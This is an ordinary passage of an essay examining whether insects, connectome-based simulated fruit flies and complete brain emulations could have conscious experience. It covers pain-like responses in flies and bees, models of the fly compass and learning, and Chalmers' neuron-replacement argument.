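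For the first two days, the injured flies behaved normally. By the fifth day they were jumping at 38 °C. The effect peaked after a week and lasted at least three weeks. The injured flies did not jump more than uninjured flies at 42 °C, and they walked at a normal speed, so a general increase in activity does not explain the effect. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) reports the same kind of sensitivity after amputation. Doctors call the human version allodynia, pain from something that is normally painless.

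Khuong and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism:

1. Pain-sensing neurons from the injured leg overexcite inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord.
2. Many of these neurons die. In the part of the cord that serves the middle legs, about 40% were gone after a week.
3. With less inhibition, weaker signals from the other legs can trigger an escape.

When the researchers prevented the inhibitory neurons from dying, the flies did not become hypersensitive. When they made the pain-sensing neurons of uninjured flies less responsive to inhibition, those flies jumped at 38 °C too.

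They found no loss of inhibitory neurons in the brain. The lasting change therefore seems to be in the nerve cord, where a lower threshold for escape could explain the jumping without any lasting unpleasant feeling. Chittka and colleagues give a similar warning about learned helplessness, in which an animal that could not escape shocks stops trying even when it can. Cockroaches without heads also show this behaviour, although it looks like despair.

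The brain does have some role in the flies' escape. Stimulating the leg of an intact fly triggered the escape response, but removing the head abolished it. Nobody knows whether the brain also influences the sensitivity itself, according to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*. A mechanism in the nerve cord also doesn't rule out experience. People with chronic nerve pain can lose inhibition in the spinal cord too, and we know their pain is real because they tell us. The flies' jumping is weaker evidence of experience than such a report.

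### Hot feeders and sweeter food

If an animal's response to harm depends on what it stands to gain, the response is more than a fixed reflex. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) illustrates this with hermit crabs that received electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in any shell, but they tolerated stronger shocks before leaving a kind of shell they preferred.

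*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee could drink from four feeders. Two held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Coloured squares marked the two pairs. After the bees had learned which colour marked which pair, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

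When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them cut their share of visits from 50% to 30%. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees were more willing to use the hot ones. The sugar concentration in the other feeders mattered more when the 40% feeders were hot than when they were cool, although the statistical evidence for this difference is modest (*P* = 0.039). The bees landed without feeding less often by the end, 1.09 times on average compared with 2.45 at the start. They seem to have chosen by remembering the feeders' colours or positions instead of testing each one, so the trade-off probably took place in the brain.

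A simple rule would produce roughly the same choices. Suppose the bee gives each feeder a score equal to its sugar concentration and subtracts 15 if it is hot. A hot 40% feeder then scores 25, which is higher than a cool feeder with 10 or 20% sugar but lower than one with 30 or 40%. The penalty of 15 is invented, but any fixed penalty works the same way. This rule is a weighted sum, which could not solve Klein and Barron's problem of the three flower patches. The experiment therefore does not show that bees have the system Klein and Barron's theory requires.

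Gibbons and colleagues say their result is consistent with pain but is not formal proof of it. They also cite a trade-off in the worm *C. elegans*, although that one did not depend on memory. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) distinguishes valuing something from feeling it. A trade-off shows that the animal weighs harm against reward, but it doesn't show whether the harm also feels bad.

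The evidence is weaker for the simulated species. Gibbons and colleagues cite a study in which hunger reduced fruit flies' reactions to harmful heat. This suggests that flies make a similar trade-off, but it does not show that they make it from memory, as the bees did.

### How far can such evidence go?

Overgaard doubts that any current measure can detect experience in an insect. Researchers can ask people what they experience, or use an indirect sign such as an eye movement or a pattern of brain activity. They know that such a sign indicates experience only because they first compared it with people's reports. Insects cannot report anything, so researchers cannot make that comparison in them, and a sign that works in humans may not mean the same thing in a brain with a different structure. Overgaard adds that the absence of a report is not evidence that an animal feels nothing.

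Chittka and colleagues accept that no single result proves that insects have experience, but argue that many lines of evidence together make it increasingly probable. This can be right only if each result is more likely in an animal with experience than in one without. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that insects have experience, then finds five independent results, each 1.2 times as likely if insects have experience as if they don't. The probability rises to 38%. If a simple mechanism makes each result just as likely without experience, the probability stays at 20%, however many results there are. The shadow experiment may be close to this second case.

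They also make a version of Fitch and colleagues' argument from function, that if insects can learn and avoid danger without conscious experience, humans should not need it for these things either. But a leaky integrator can keep an animal away from danger for a while, and human feelings may have evolved for harder tasks that insects cannot do.

Birch suggests getting better evidence through masking, in which a second image immediately follows a very brief first one. In people, the first image can then influence behaviour without being consciously seen. Birch assumes that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier than unconscious perception does. Researchers could look for the same abilities in an insect and check whether masking removes them together while leaving simpler responses intact. This would not fully answer Overgaard's objection, because the list of abilities still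 comes from humans. But such a result would be harder to explain by a single simple mechanism than a lasting response to a shadow.

Many specialists now think the existing evidence is enough to take the possibility of insect consciousness seriously. In April 2024, Birch and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Andrews writes in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that they worked out the text with 39 scholars. The declaration says there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds. For a wider group that includes insects, it says the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2024).

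*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* does not say that insects are conscious or give a probability that they are. It advises people to consider the welfare of any animal for which consciousness is a realistic possibility. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls even this wording a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. By then the number of signatories had grown from more than 280 to 480, which shows how many researchers agree but adds no evidence about flies.

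### What other theories imply for a fly

Theories of consciousness can say which abilities matter, and three of them make demands that researchers can compare with what flies do. (Integrated information theory is different, because it looks at a system's physical structure and not at its abilities.)

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and decisions. Overgaard points out that whether insects could be conscious under this theory depends on the version. Some versions require networks in the prefrontal cortex, which flies do not have. Others require only that information be shared in the right way. He cites research suggesting that insects have attention and that bees and flies have working memory, which holds information briefly while it is used. These abilities fit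 a workspace but do not show that a fly's brain has one, which would take evidence that the same information reaches many systems together.

Birch's dilemma of demandingness applies here too. In humans, the information also reaches systems for speech and for thinking about other people's minds, and the theory does not specify how many of these systems an animal can lack and still be conscious. If it can lack almost all of them, very simple robots might count as conscious under the theory.

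According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the animal has another mental state about it. Seeing red, for example, would be conscious only if the animal also represented itself as seeing red. Chittka and colleagues discuss the closest evidence from insects, an experiment in which honeybees could leave a visual test without choosing. The bees got sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for mistakes. They left more often when the test was hard, which improved their success rate, and they applied the same strategy to a new test. They may have sensed their own uncertainty, or they may have learned to avoid displays they associated with quinine. The evidence for honeybees is therefore mixed, and Chittka and colleagues give no comparable result for flies.

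Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that unlimited associative learning is a sign of experience. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, connect events that are separated in time, and build on earlier learning. Flies have at least part of this ability. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) reports that they can learn to avoid an odour after a single pairing with electric shock and still remember it a day later. They can also learn the connection when there is a gap between the signal and the shock, so they must retain some trace of the signal. Various insects can learn that a signal's meaning has changed.

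Chittka and colleagues object that basic associative learning falls well short of what consciousness requires. Learning in worms and spinal cords supports this objection, but Ginsburg and Jablonka require more than basic associative learning. A fair test of their theory would check whether a single species has all the abilities they require. On the evidence here, a fly meets some of their conditions and may meet those of the more permissive workspace theories, but it has not been shown to meet those of higher-order theories.

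### Why a simulated fly does not gain the same support

A few lines of code could add the leaky integrator to a simulated fly, which would then do much of what Gibson and colleagues observed in real flies. Similarly, a rule that subtracts a penalty for heat would make a simulated bee trade pain-like avoidance against sugar. We would know exactly why each program behaved as it did, so we would not need to suppose that either felt anything.

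Chittka and colleagues answer the objection that a robot could do everything an insect does. They reply that engineers can use any method that produces the result they want, while insects evolved and use different materials and computations, so a robot's success tells us little about how an insect does the same thing. This is a good defence of the evidence from insects, but it also means that the evidence doesn't apply to a simulated fly just because it behaves like a fly. Some of its behaviour may come from the programmer, as with the walking steps in NeuroMechFly, which the researchers copied from a real fly.

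Researchers might instead build a model using only measurements of a fly's neurons and synapses, including the conditions under which its inhibitory neurons die, without programming in the behaviour. If removing a leg made this model sensitive to harmless heat several days later, they would have good evidence that it had captured the mechanism Khuong and colleagues found. Whether the model felt pain would still depend on whether that mechanism, or anything else it had copied, produces pain in a real fly.

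## Do today's simulated flies have what the case for insect experience relies on?

Today's simulated flies mostly lack what the case for insect experience relies on. The fly connectomes contain much of the relevant wiring, but nobody has shown a simulated fly combining a sense of direction, a bodily need and learned values to decide what to do. This counts against the argument's second premise, that the simulation has the features that give real insects experience, if insects have experience at all.

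Klein and Barron's 2025 theory is a good guide to what to look for: correction for the insect's own movement, internal states such as hunger, learned value, and estimates of how well each possible action would serve several goals. These also have to work together, since how much food is worth to an insect depends on how hungry it is.

A model can fall short on a feature because the map lacks the wiring, the wiring produces the wrong activity, or the activity has no effect on the body. The studies below do not compare the models with Klein and Barron's list, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the studies' results.

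| Feature | Is the wiring in the connectome? | Does a running model reproduce the activity? | Does the activity guide a simulated body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, corrected for the fly's own turns | Yes | Only in models of the heading circuit alone | No |
| Internal state, such as hunger | Partly: the neurons, but not how far their chemicals spread | No | No |
| Learned value | Mostly | Partly, with an added learning rule and an artificial dopamine signal | Yes, through a hand-written steering rule |
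| Comparison of competing goals | Unknown | Only simple conflicts, such as sugar against bitter | Barely |
| Continuous feedback among these | Yes, as possible routes | Not shown | No |

### A compass that works by itself

Researchers have built working models of the fly's compass from connectome data, but only as a separate circuit. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, took 155 neurons of the heading circuit from FlyWire and gave them firing rates *r* that follow

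*τ* d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + clip(*G*<sub>E</sub>*W*<sub>E</sub>*r* − *G*<sub>I</sub>*W*<sub>I</sub>*r* + *b* + *I*)

plus some random noise. *W*<sub>E</sub> and *W*<sub>I</sub> come from the connectome and give each connection's share of a neuron's excitatory or inhibitory input. *I* is the signal from landmarks or turning, *b* is a constant input, and "clip" keeps every rate between 0 and 1. *G*<sub>E</sub> and *G*<sub>I</sub> set the overall strength of excitation and inhibition, which the connectome does not supply.

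Liu tried 400 sets of values for six unknown quantities, including these two. In each run, the model received a heading and then had to keep it without further input, as a fly does in the dark. The bump of activity that marks the heading survived with 42% of the sets. When Liu shuffled one group of connections in the circuit, the bump survived with only 5% or 10% of the sets, depending on the group. When Liu rewired the whole circuit, it never survived. With the real wiring, stimulating the neurons that signal turns moved the bump in the correct direction in 86% of the cases where it could persist.

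The balance between excitation and inhibition mattered most. The brain model by Shiu and colleagues has no separate control for this balance, because one constant scales both excitation and inhibition. It might still hold a bump if the synapse counts happened to give a workable balance. Spiking neurons can produce the heading signal. Minnick and colleagues cite an earlier spiking model that reproduced it over a wide range of parameters, though that model used a catalogue of cell types instead of a full connectome.

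An accurate compass needs much closer tuning. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks to remember a heading using the wiring of four flies. The trained networks were off by at most 1.6 degrees. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

Suppose something nudges the bump slightly around the ring. In a perfect compass, the bump stays in its new position, so 100% of the shift remains. Yad and Nabila measured the fraction that remained after every two time steps, and in their trained networks it was typically within about 1% of that ideal. If the fraction were 0.99, 82% of the shift would remain after 40 steps. If it were 0.90, only 12% would remain, and the bump would slide back towards one of a few favoured headings. A small change to all the connections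 is enough to move the network away from the ideal.

This is consistent with Liu's result. Liu scored memory by the cosine of the error, and the five best sets of values averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a constant error of about 28 degrees. Many sets of values therefore give a rough sense of direction, but few give a precise one. Real flies' compasses are imperfect too, and drifted gradually in the dark in the recordings that Yad and Nabila analysed.

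Each set of tuned values also works for only one fly's wiring. When Yad and Nabila used the values from one fly with another fly's wiring, the median error was between 82 and 92 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Real flies can hold a heading although no two have identical wiring, so each animal probably has some mechanism that adjusts the balance, which models with fixed values lack.

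### The compass inside a whole nervous system

Neither Minnick and colleagues nor Muñoz Arias reports a heading bump in a model of the whole nervous system. There is good reason not to expect one in the model by Minnick and colleagues. Landmarks act on the compass through neurons that inhibit parts of it, and this inhibition cannot produce a bump if all the compass neurons start out silent.

The compass would also steer the body poorly. The PFL3 steering cells drive the legs on the wrong side, and BANC has 8 of them on one side and 17 on the other. This imbalance would make the fly settle on a course about 12 degrees from its goal, according to the cosine calculation of how these cells produce a turn, with *φ* at 60 degrees and every cell contributing equally.

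In Muñoz Arias's simulation, the fly's own turns did not change what it saw, because he calculated the images for a fly standing still and replayed them while the fly walked. A rotating pattern replayed this way steered the MaleCNS fly by about 4 degrees a second, but the experiment could not test whether the brain corrects vision for the fly's own movement.

His flying models did sense their own rotation, using simulated halteres, the small beating organs behind a fly's wings. When he rolled the body, the haltere signals changed the activity of the steering motor neurons in a way that would oppose the roll. In free flight, however, the signals did not correct the fly's course after a push.

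### Hunger and thirst

A thirsty fly extends its proboscis when it tastes water. Stimulating the water-sensing neurons makes MN9, the proboscis motor neuron, fire in the FlyWire model by Shiu and colleagues but not in the BANC model by Minnick and colleagues. Neither model represents thirst, so the same stimulus always has roughly the same effect in a given model.

In real flies, hunger controls both how strongly food smells attract the fly and its learning about food. It acts through neurons that release amines, a group of chemicals that includes dopamine and octopamine. Klein and Barron add that other amine-releasing circuits activate the outputs of the mushroom bodies when the fly enters a place it associates with feeding.

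The connectomes include many of the neurons involved in states such as hunger, but Shiu and colleagues model amine-releasing neurons as ordinary excitatory ones. In their model, a spike's effect on the next neuron falls to about 1.4% of its peak after 100 milliseconds, whereas hunger lasts for hours. Activity circulating around a loop of neurons could preserve a state for longer, but something would have to start that activity when the fly ran short of food.

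Today's simulated bodies never run short of food, because NeuroMechFly and flybody have no digestion or energy reserves. Muñoz Arias tracked how much energy every simulated muscle used but did not connect this to any need for food. Eon Systems acknowledges that hunger, arousal, mating state and recent experience change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus.

A programmer could easily add a hunger variable and multiply the attraction of food by it. The simulated fly would then look for food only when hungry, but this would be another hand-written rule and wouldn't show whether the model neurons handle hunger as a real fly's do.

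### Learned value

Models reproduce learned value better than the other features. When Minnick and colleagues let simulated dopamine weaken the output synapses of active Kenyon cells, their model learned to avoid an odour. After a single training episode, the firing of output neurons that promote approach fell from 103 spikes per 50 milliseconds to 37, while the firing of those that promote avoidance stayed at about 50, so the balance shifted from approach to avoidance.

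The program set when the model received dopamine. In a real fly, dopamine neurons control this, and they receive signals from other neurons, including the mushroom bodies' own output neurons, so what the fly has already learned can influence what it learns next. Minnick and colleagues suggest replacing their artificial signal with one from the network's own dopamine neurons. BANC may also undercount the connections involved, since it records an average of 37 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

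Liu tested learning more widely in a model of the mushroom bodies with no simulated fly body attached. The model learned to associate 60 odours with reward or punishment, one after another, and Liu then tested how many it remembered. The real wiring, which carries reward and punishment signals to different output neurons, clearly helped. In 88% of the parameter sets where the model could learn, the real wiring did better than a version in which Liu mixed up the two kinds of signal, and it never did worse.

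But Liu's model rarely learned unless its mix of active Kenyon cells differed from a real fly's. Kenyon cells come in three main types. Imaging of real flies suggests that an average odour activates about 30% of the type called α′β′, 10% of αβ and 7% of γ. FlyWire has 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells of these types, so α′β′ cells should make up about 44% of the active ones. When Liu set their share close to this figure, the model met the standard for learning with only 1 of 120 parameter sets. Copies of the model with connections shuffled between cell types met it with about 30% of parameter sets.

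Flies learn smells, so this failure is evidence against the model rather than the fly's wiring. Liu suggests that the model may lack some of the feedback that controls Kenyon cells, or may misrepresent what the α′β′ cells' outputs do. Until someone fixes it, the model does not show that the connectome's wiring produces learned value from the activity in a real fly.

Even if a model learned perfectly, the values it learned would have to reach the central complex to guide the fly as Klein and Barron describe. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, the mushroom bodies instead send a single number to the hand-written steering rule.

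### Competing goals

That number is also too simple for Klein and Barron's theory, which requires a separate value for each goal. The number is a single weighted sum of spikes for approach and avoidance, so it isn't enough to solve the bee's problem of the three flower patches.

The models resolve some simple conflicts. In BANC, moderate stimulation of bitter-sensing neurons cut MN9's response to sugar by 60%, and strong stimulation almost stopped it. The two tastes have opposing effects here, but both affect a single decision, whether to eat.

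Muñoz Arias found a conflict between walking forwards and backing away in MaleCNS. When he touched one of the simulated fly's antennae, it usually backed away if it had no forward command. If it was walking under a moderate forward command, it almost stopped. Under a full command it barely slowed down, from 14.5 to between 13.5 and 13.9 millimetres a second. The outcome depended on the strength of the command, but Muñoz Arias chose that strength himself, and a ready-made controller moved the legs. Neither response occurred in BANC.

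Eon's fly interrupts its search for food to clean itself, which makes it look more like an animal with priorities. But Eon Systems does not explain whether the brain model or the controllers make the fly stop walking. A fixed rule that puts grooming before walking would look the same in the video.

Behaviour of this kind would be limited evidence, because Klein and Barron tie experience to estimating values rather than to choosing between actions. A stronger test would be to look for neurons in the model whose activity represents an action's value for one goal separately from its value for another.

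### Feedback between the regions

The connectome does contain routes along which these processes could influence each other. Kopel (2026), in *Does a label survive the loop?*, studied these routes by calculating where an imaginary walker would go if it moved between neurons, choosing each connection with a probability proportional to its number of synapses. For a signal to keep returning to the same group of neurons, the walker should not leave that group too quickly.

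In the male connectome, Kopel found a group of 727 neurons made up of the compass and some of its visual inputs. The walker had only a 12% chance of leaving this group at each step, compared with more than 99% for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The mushroom bodies were less closed. The walker had a 37% chance of leaving them at each step, and when it did, it reached the central complex about 12 times as often as expected by chance. Amine-releasing neurons had 6 to 10 times their usual share of the connections between the compass group and other neurons, although fast transmitters still carried about 85% of the exchange.

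Kopel then set five criteria in advance and tested BANC against them. The map met all five, one of them narrowly, but failed two when Kopel left out connections of only one or two synapses. Shuffling the individual neurons within each cell type made no difference, so the pattern depends on which cell types connect. These results support the claim that the fly has the wiring Klein and Barron describe, but Kopel states that passing the tests is not evidence of experience.

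They also reveal little about what happens when the network runs. Kopel's walker crosses an inhibitory synapse as easily as an excitatory one. The network of Minnick and colleagues has no background activity, so the central complex's mostly inhibitory outputs have nothing to suppress, and many of these routes have no effect in the model.

Some feedback does run through the body; for example, when a simulated fly moves, the smells it detects change. This is a closed loop, but not one in which hunger changes the value of a smell, that value changes the fly's goal, and the fly compares the goal with its current heading.

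### What the connectomes leave out

Better wiring maps alone will not fill these gaps, because much of what is missing does not appear in a list of neurons and synapses.

| Missing from most whole-brain models | Evidence from real flies | Features affected |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Amines make food smells attractive to hungry flies | Internal state, learned value, comparison of goals |
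| Most gap junctions | They carry excitation in the first centre for smell and part of the escape signal | Learned value of smells, rapid responses |
| Changes in synapses | Learning weakens Kenyon cell outputs, and experience changes how landmarks affect the compass | Learned value, heading |
| Differences among neurons | α′β′ cells respond to odours more readily than other Kenyon cells | Learned value, heading |
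| Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system | Lasting sensitivity after an injury depends on calcium in astrocytes, a type of glia | Long-lasting internal states |
| Hormones and bodily needs | Hunger determines whether a fly learns about food | Internal state, learned value |

Neuromodulators are especially hard to add. A modeller would need to know when neurons release them, how far they spread and which cells have receptors for them. The worm experiments showed that chemical signals can also reach neurons with no direct connection to the cell that released them.

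Gap junctions are easier to add where biologists know they exist. When Muñoz Arias added them to the escape circuit, the jump motor neuron responded to every spike in the giant fibre after 0.2 milliseconds, close to the 0.3 milliseconds in real flies.

Leaving out gap junctions can also make a model too active, as it did in the antennal lobe of BANC. The map has no transmitter prediction for the APL neuron, which normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, so Muñoz Arias's default rule treated it as excitatory. Before he corrected both problems, a smell could trigger self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. A model in this state cannot represent which smell is present, let alone the smell's value.

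Giving every neuron the same properties causes an error that is harder to notice. In a version of Liu's mushroom-body model in which all Kenyon cells were equally excitable, only 2% to 8% of the active cells belonged to the α′β′ type, far below the 44% that imaging suggests. Its performance did not reveal the error, because that version learned well and made the real wiring look better than the shuffled copies.

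One model includes glia but does not simulate anything they do in a fly. Minnick and colleagues simulated every cell in BANC's list of connections, including 6,281 labelled as glia, and gave the glia the same spiking equations as neurons. This had little effect, because all the non-neuronal cells together make only 0.07% of the output synapses.

Bodily needs may be the most serious omission for the question of experience. Whether the simulated flies eat has no effect on the condition of their bodies, so a positive value for food isn't connected to any need.

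### What people have said about the virtual flies

Eon Systems does not claim in its technical account that its fly is conscious. Wissner-Gross's claims, as quoted by Futurism, are about behaviour. He described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". This overstates the brain model's role, since other software supplied the walking movements and the visual input had little effect.

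Mineault, who denies that virtual fly brains are conscious, wrote in September 2026 that a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem". By the end of November, Minnick and colleagues and Muñoz Arias had both described closed loops that used a connectome of the brain and nerve cord. So the lack of a loop no longer counts against every simulated fly, although both models still needed ready-made controllers for coordinated walking. The missing bodily needs and the untested heading signal are better reasons for doubt because they apply to these newer models too.

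The fear that simulated flies are being tortured is most concrete for the fly that plays Doom, because damage to the player triggers its dopamine neurons. Dopamine can signal punishment in a real fly, but in simulations of this kind it weakens certain synapses. A change in synaptic strength is not enough to show suffering, as learning in worms and isolated spinal cords also illustrates.

The designer and blogger Matt Webb also thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the experiments still make him uneasy (Webb 2026, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*). This is because the map comes from a living animal, and he believes the pattern of its neurons captures something essential about the fly. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient AI will descend from a connectome like this one, which adds to his unease.

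The first reason gives little support to the idea that the present models feel anything, because a map can preserve the pattern of connections while the running model lacks the activity those connections support in a fly. The second reason is about what later systems might be like, and Webb calls it highly speculative. He expects a sentient AI to run continuously and learn from its own experience. The basic model by Shiu and colleagues does not learn, and Minnick and colleagues ran their navigation tests for 20 seconds at a time.

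Webb's main concern is that people are not taking the connectome seriously, though he does not want them to stop experimenting. He fears that people who get used to treating a simulated fly as a joke may do the same with a simulated cat or a human baby. This could happen even if today's simulated flies feel nothing, but only if habits formed with simple simulations carry over to more complete ones. Webb offers no evidence that they do.

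## Would a complete emulation have whatever experience the insect has?

If an insect has experience, a complete emulation would have it too, provided that experience depends only on how the parts of the nervous system affect one another. This is the third premise of the argument for experience in a simulated insect. Chalmers (1995) defends it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* with a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) The thought experiment relies on what the person would say and believe, so it is much weaker when applied to a fly.

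### What a complete emulation has to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system such as a brain with two rules:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

For a fly, the state *x* would include the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. The input *I* comes from the senses, and the output *O* goes to the muscles. A simulation only has to produce the right output for a given input. An emulation must also follow the same rule *f*, so that each of its states leads to the state that would come next in the fly. It can store the voltages in any format, as long as each state of the fly corresponds to exactly one state of the program.

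In practice, an emulation cannot match a brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two copies do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the looser standard that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulated fly that met this standard would soon behave differently from the original, but it would still do something the original might have done.

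*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues just qualifies, since its 127,400 neurons are 91% of the 139,255 in FlyWire. They also use other scales. At the demanding end of these, a model has many cell types, neurons divided into compartments, synapses that grow and disappear, and several neuromodulators that affect one another, and it covers roughly the whole body.

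Collecting this information is only part of the work. Randal Koene took part in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, but in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) he criticizes the report for dealing almost entirely with the brain's structure. The report does not explicitly address system identification, which means working out how an unknown component responds to its inputs. The proposed project to measure every worm neuron's input-output function is an attempt at system identification for a whole animal.

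Checking the finished emulation would also be hard. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

### How much detail does experience need?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. The first two describe mental processes or whole brain regions, and each later level includes more of the biology.

| Level | What the model adds | What this could capture in a fly |
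|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | Slow patterns, such as a stepping rhythm |
| 4 | Spikes and changing states of synapses | The timing of signals |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and modulation | Differences in how neurons respond |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | The spread of dopamine and similar chemicals |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | Slow changes, such as long-term memory |
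| 8–11 | The structure and position of molecules, down to quantum effects | Chance events in single molecules |

The nerve-cord model by Pugliese and colleagues is at about level 3, and the brain model by Shiu and colleagues is at about level 4. Most people at the 2007 workshop expected a human brain emulation to need levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that details from level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

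A modeller can leave out fine detail only if larger events do not depend on it, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light will grow or decay without following every atom, because the atoms affect the light only through their combined behaviour. They cannot ignore small eddies in turbulent water, because the larger flow depends on them. If the brain has no scale separation at any workable level, whole-brain emulation is impossible.

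Researchers can find the right level of detail for modelling behaviour by testing a model's predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details are essential "strictly empirical", but they set consciousness aside. Two models with different levels of detail might predict a fly's behaviour equally well, and no further test of behaviour would show which had the fly's experience.

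The answer depends on one's theory of experience. If experience arises when a brain shares information widely, level 3 or 4 might be enough. Klein and Barron's theory requires a system that converts hunger, learned values and spatial information into a common framework. A level 4 model might do this if it also included the slow chemical signals that represent hunger. If the chemistry itself gives feelings their character, the emulation would need level 6 or lower, and possibly real chemicals instead of numbers that represent them.

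Sandberg and Bostrom list separate criteria for a successful emulation. One is that the model shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. Another is that it resembles one particular individual. A third, "mind emulation", is that it produces the same kind of subjective states as the original brain. They say it is not obvious whether meeting the other criteria would guarantee this one. An emulation of a typical fly might have a typical fly's experience, if flies have any, but to inherit what a particular fly has learned, it would also need the synaptic changes that learning made in that fly.

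### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

Chalmers proposes that two systems have the same experience if they have the same functional organization. By this he means the pattern of cause and effect among their parts, in enough detail to determine how each system would behave in any situation. He thinks that describing a brain neuron by neuron probably provides enough detail. For a fly, his argument would go as follows:

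1. Suppose a living fly has experience, but a silicon copy with the same functional organization has none.
2. Replace one of the fly's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. Small converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals of its neighbours.
3. Replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly.
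4. Continue until every neuron is a chip, along with any glia that matter. The fly behaves normally throughout.
5. The fly had experience at the start and has none at the end, so its experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually.
6. If neither is plausible, the supposition in step 1 is probably wrong, and the silicon fly has experience too.

Chalmers rejects the idea that experience would disappear suddenly, because replacing a single neuron could then remove an entire field of experience. Someone could turn the experience on and off by switching between the neuron and the chip that replaced it. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this, and any particular place for the jump to occur would be arbitrary.

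Chalmers argues against gradual fading by imagining a man called Joe at a basketball game, with many of his neurons already replaced. Joe's experience has faded, so he sees pale pink where he used to see bright red. But his brain works exactly as before, so he still says and believes that the players' shirts are bright red. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone rational and attentive could be wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

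A second version replaces one circuit instead of the whole brain. Surgeons install a silicon copy of part of a person's visual system, with a switch that puts either the original or the copy in control. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, without the person noticing any change even while looking straight at it.

### What remains when the subject cannot report?

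A half-replaced fly has no beliefs about its experience, so it would not be wrong about that experience. Chalmers limits his claim about accurate judgments to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". He also uses a human subject throughout, so the following points extend his argument.

Nothing in step 5 is absurd if the fly's experience fades. The smell of banana might become fainter while the fly walks towards it at the same speed. Searle's alternative is also less strange for a fly. He imagined a person who goes blind during the replacement and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that the person's brain is working exactly as before, so he cannot have formed the new belief that he is blind. A fly's experience could disappear without the fly needing any new belief.

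The version with the switch has the same weakness. Flies' brains respond when one flash of light in a series has a different colour, so one might expect a similar response if the switch changed how a colour looked to the fly. There would be none, because both circuits send the same signals. But the response may depend on signals from the eye rather than on experience, in which case we would expect none even if the colour did look different.

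The case against sudden disappearance still applies, because it does not depend on reports. According to a discussion on Downes.ca (2024), small changes to single neurons also rarely have dramatic effects, since consciousness in people seems to belong to large groups of neurons. This is less true of flies, because one neuron is about 0.0007% of a fly's brain, and some, such as the APL neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells, affect thousands of others. But a chip in place of APL would inhibit the same cells in the same way, so it is still hard to see why the replacement would end the fly's experience.

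Chalmers also points out that when experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the brain's functioning changes too. Similarly, he says that a dog has less rich colour experience than a person and a visual system that distinguishes fewer colours. A fly whose experience faded while its neurons kept working normally would break this pattern. But every known example involves living neurons, and nobody has observed what happens when the material changes and the functioning stays the same.

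It is better to apply the argument to people first and then extend it to flies. If replacing a person's neurons with chips preserves experience, the material probably does not matter in general, since it would be odd if silicon could support human vision and pain but not whatever a fly feels. The premise about flies then depends on how well the argument works for people, and several philosophers think it can be resisted.

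Eric Schwitzgebel raises an objection he calls the audience problem, summarized on Downes.ca. The argument he objects to is meant to persuade people who would not believe a silicon robot that claimed to be conscious. But these people have no clear reason to believe the same claim from someone whose brain is half silicon. If they don't trust such reports, it is less surprising that Joe's could be wrong.

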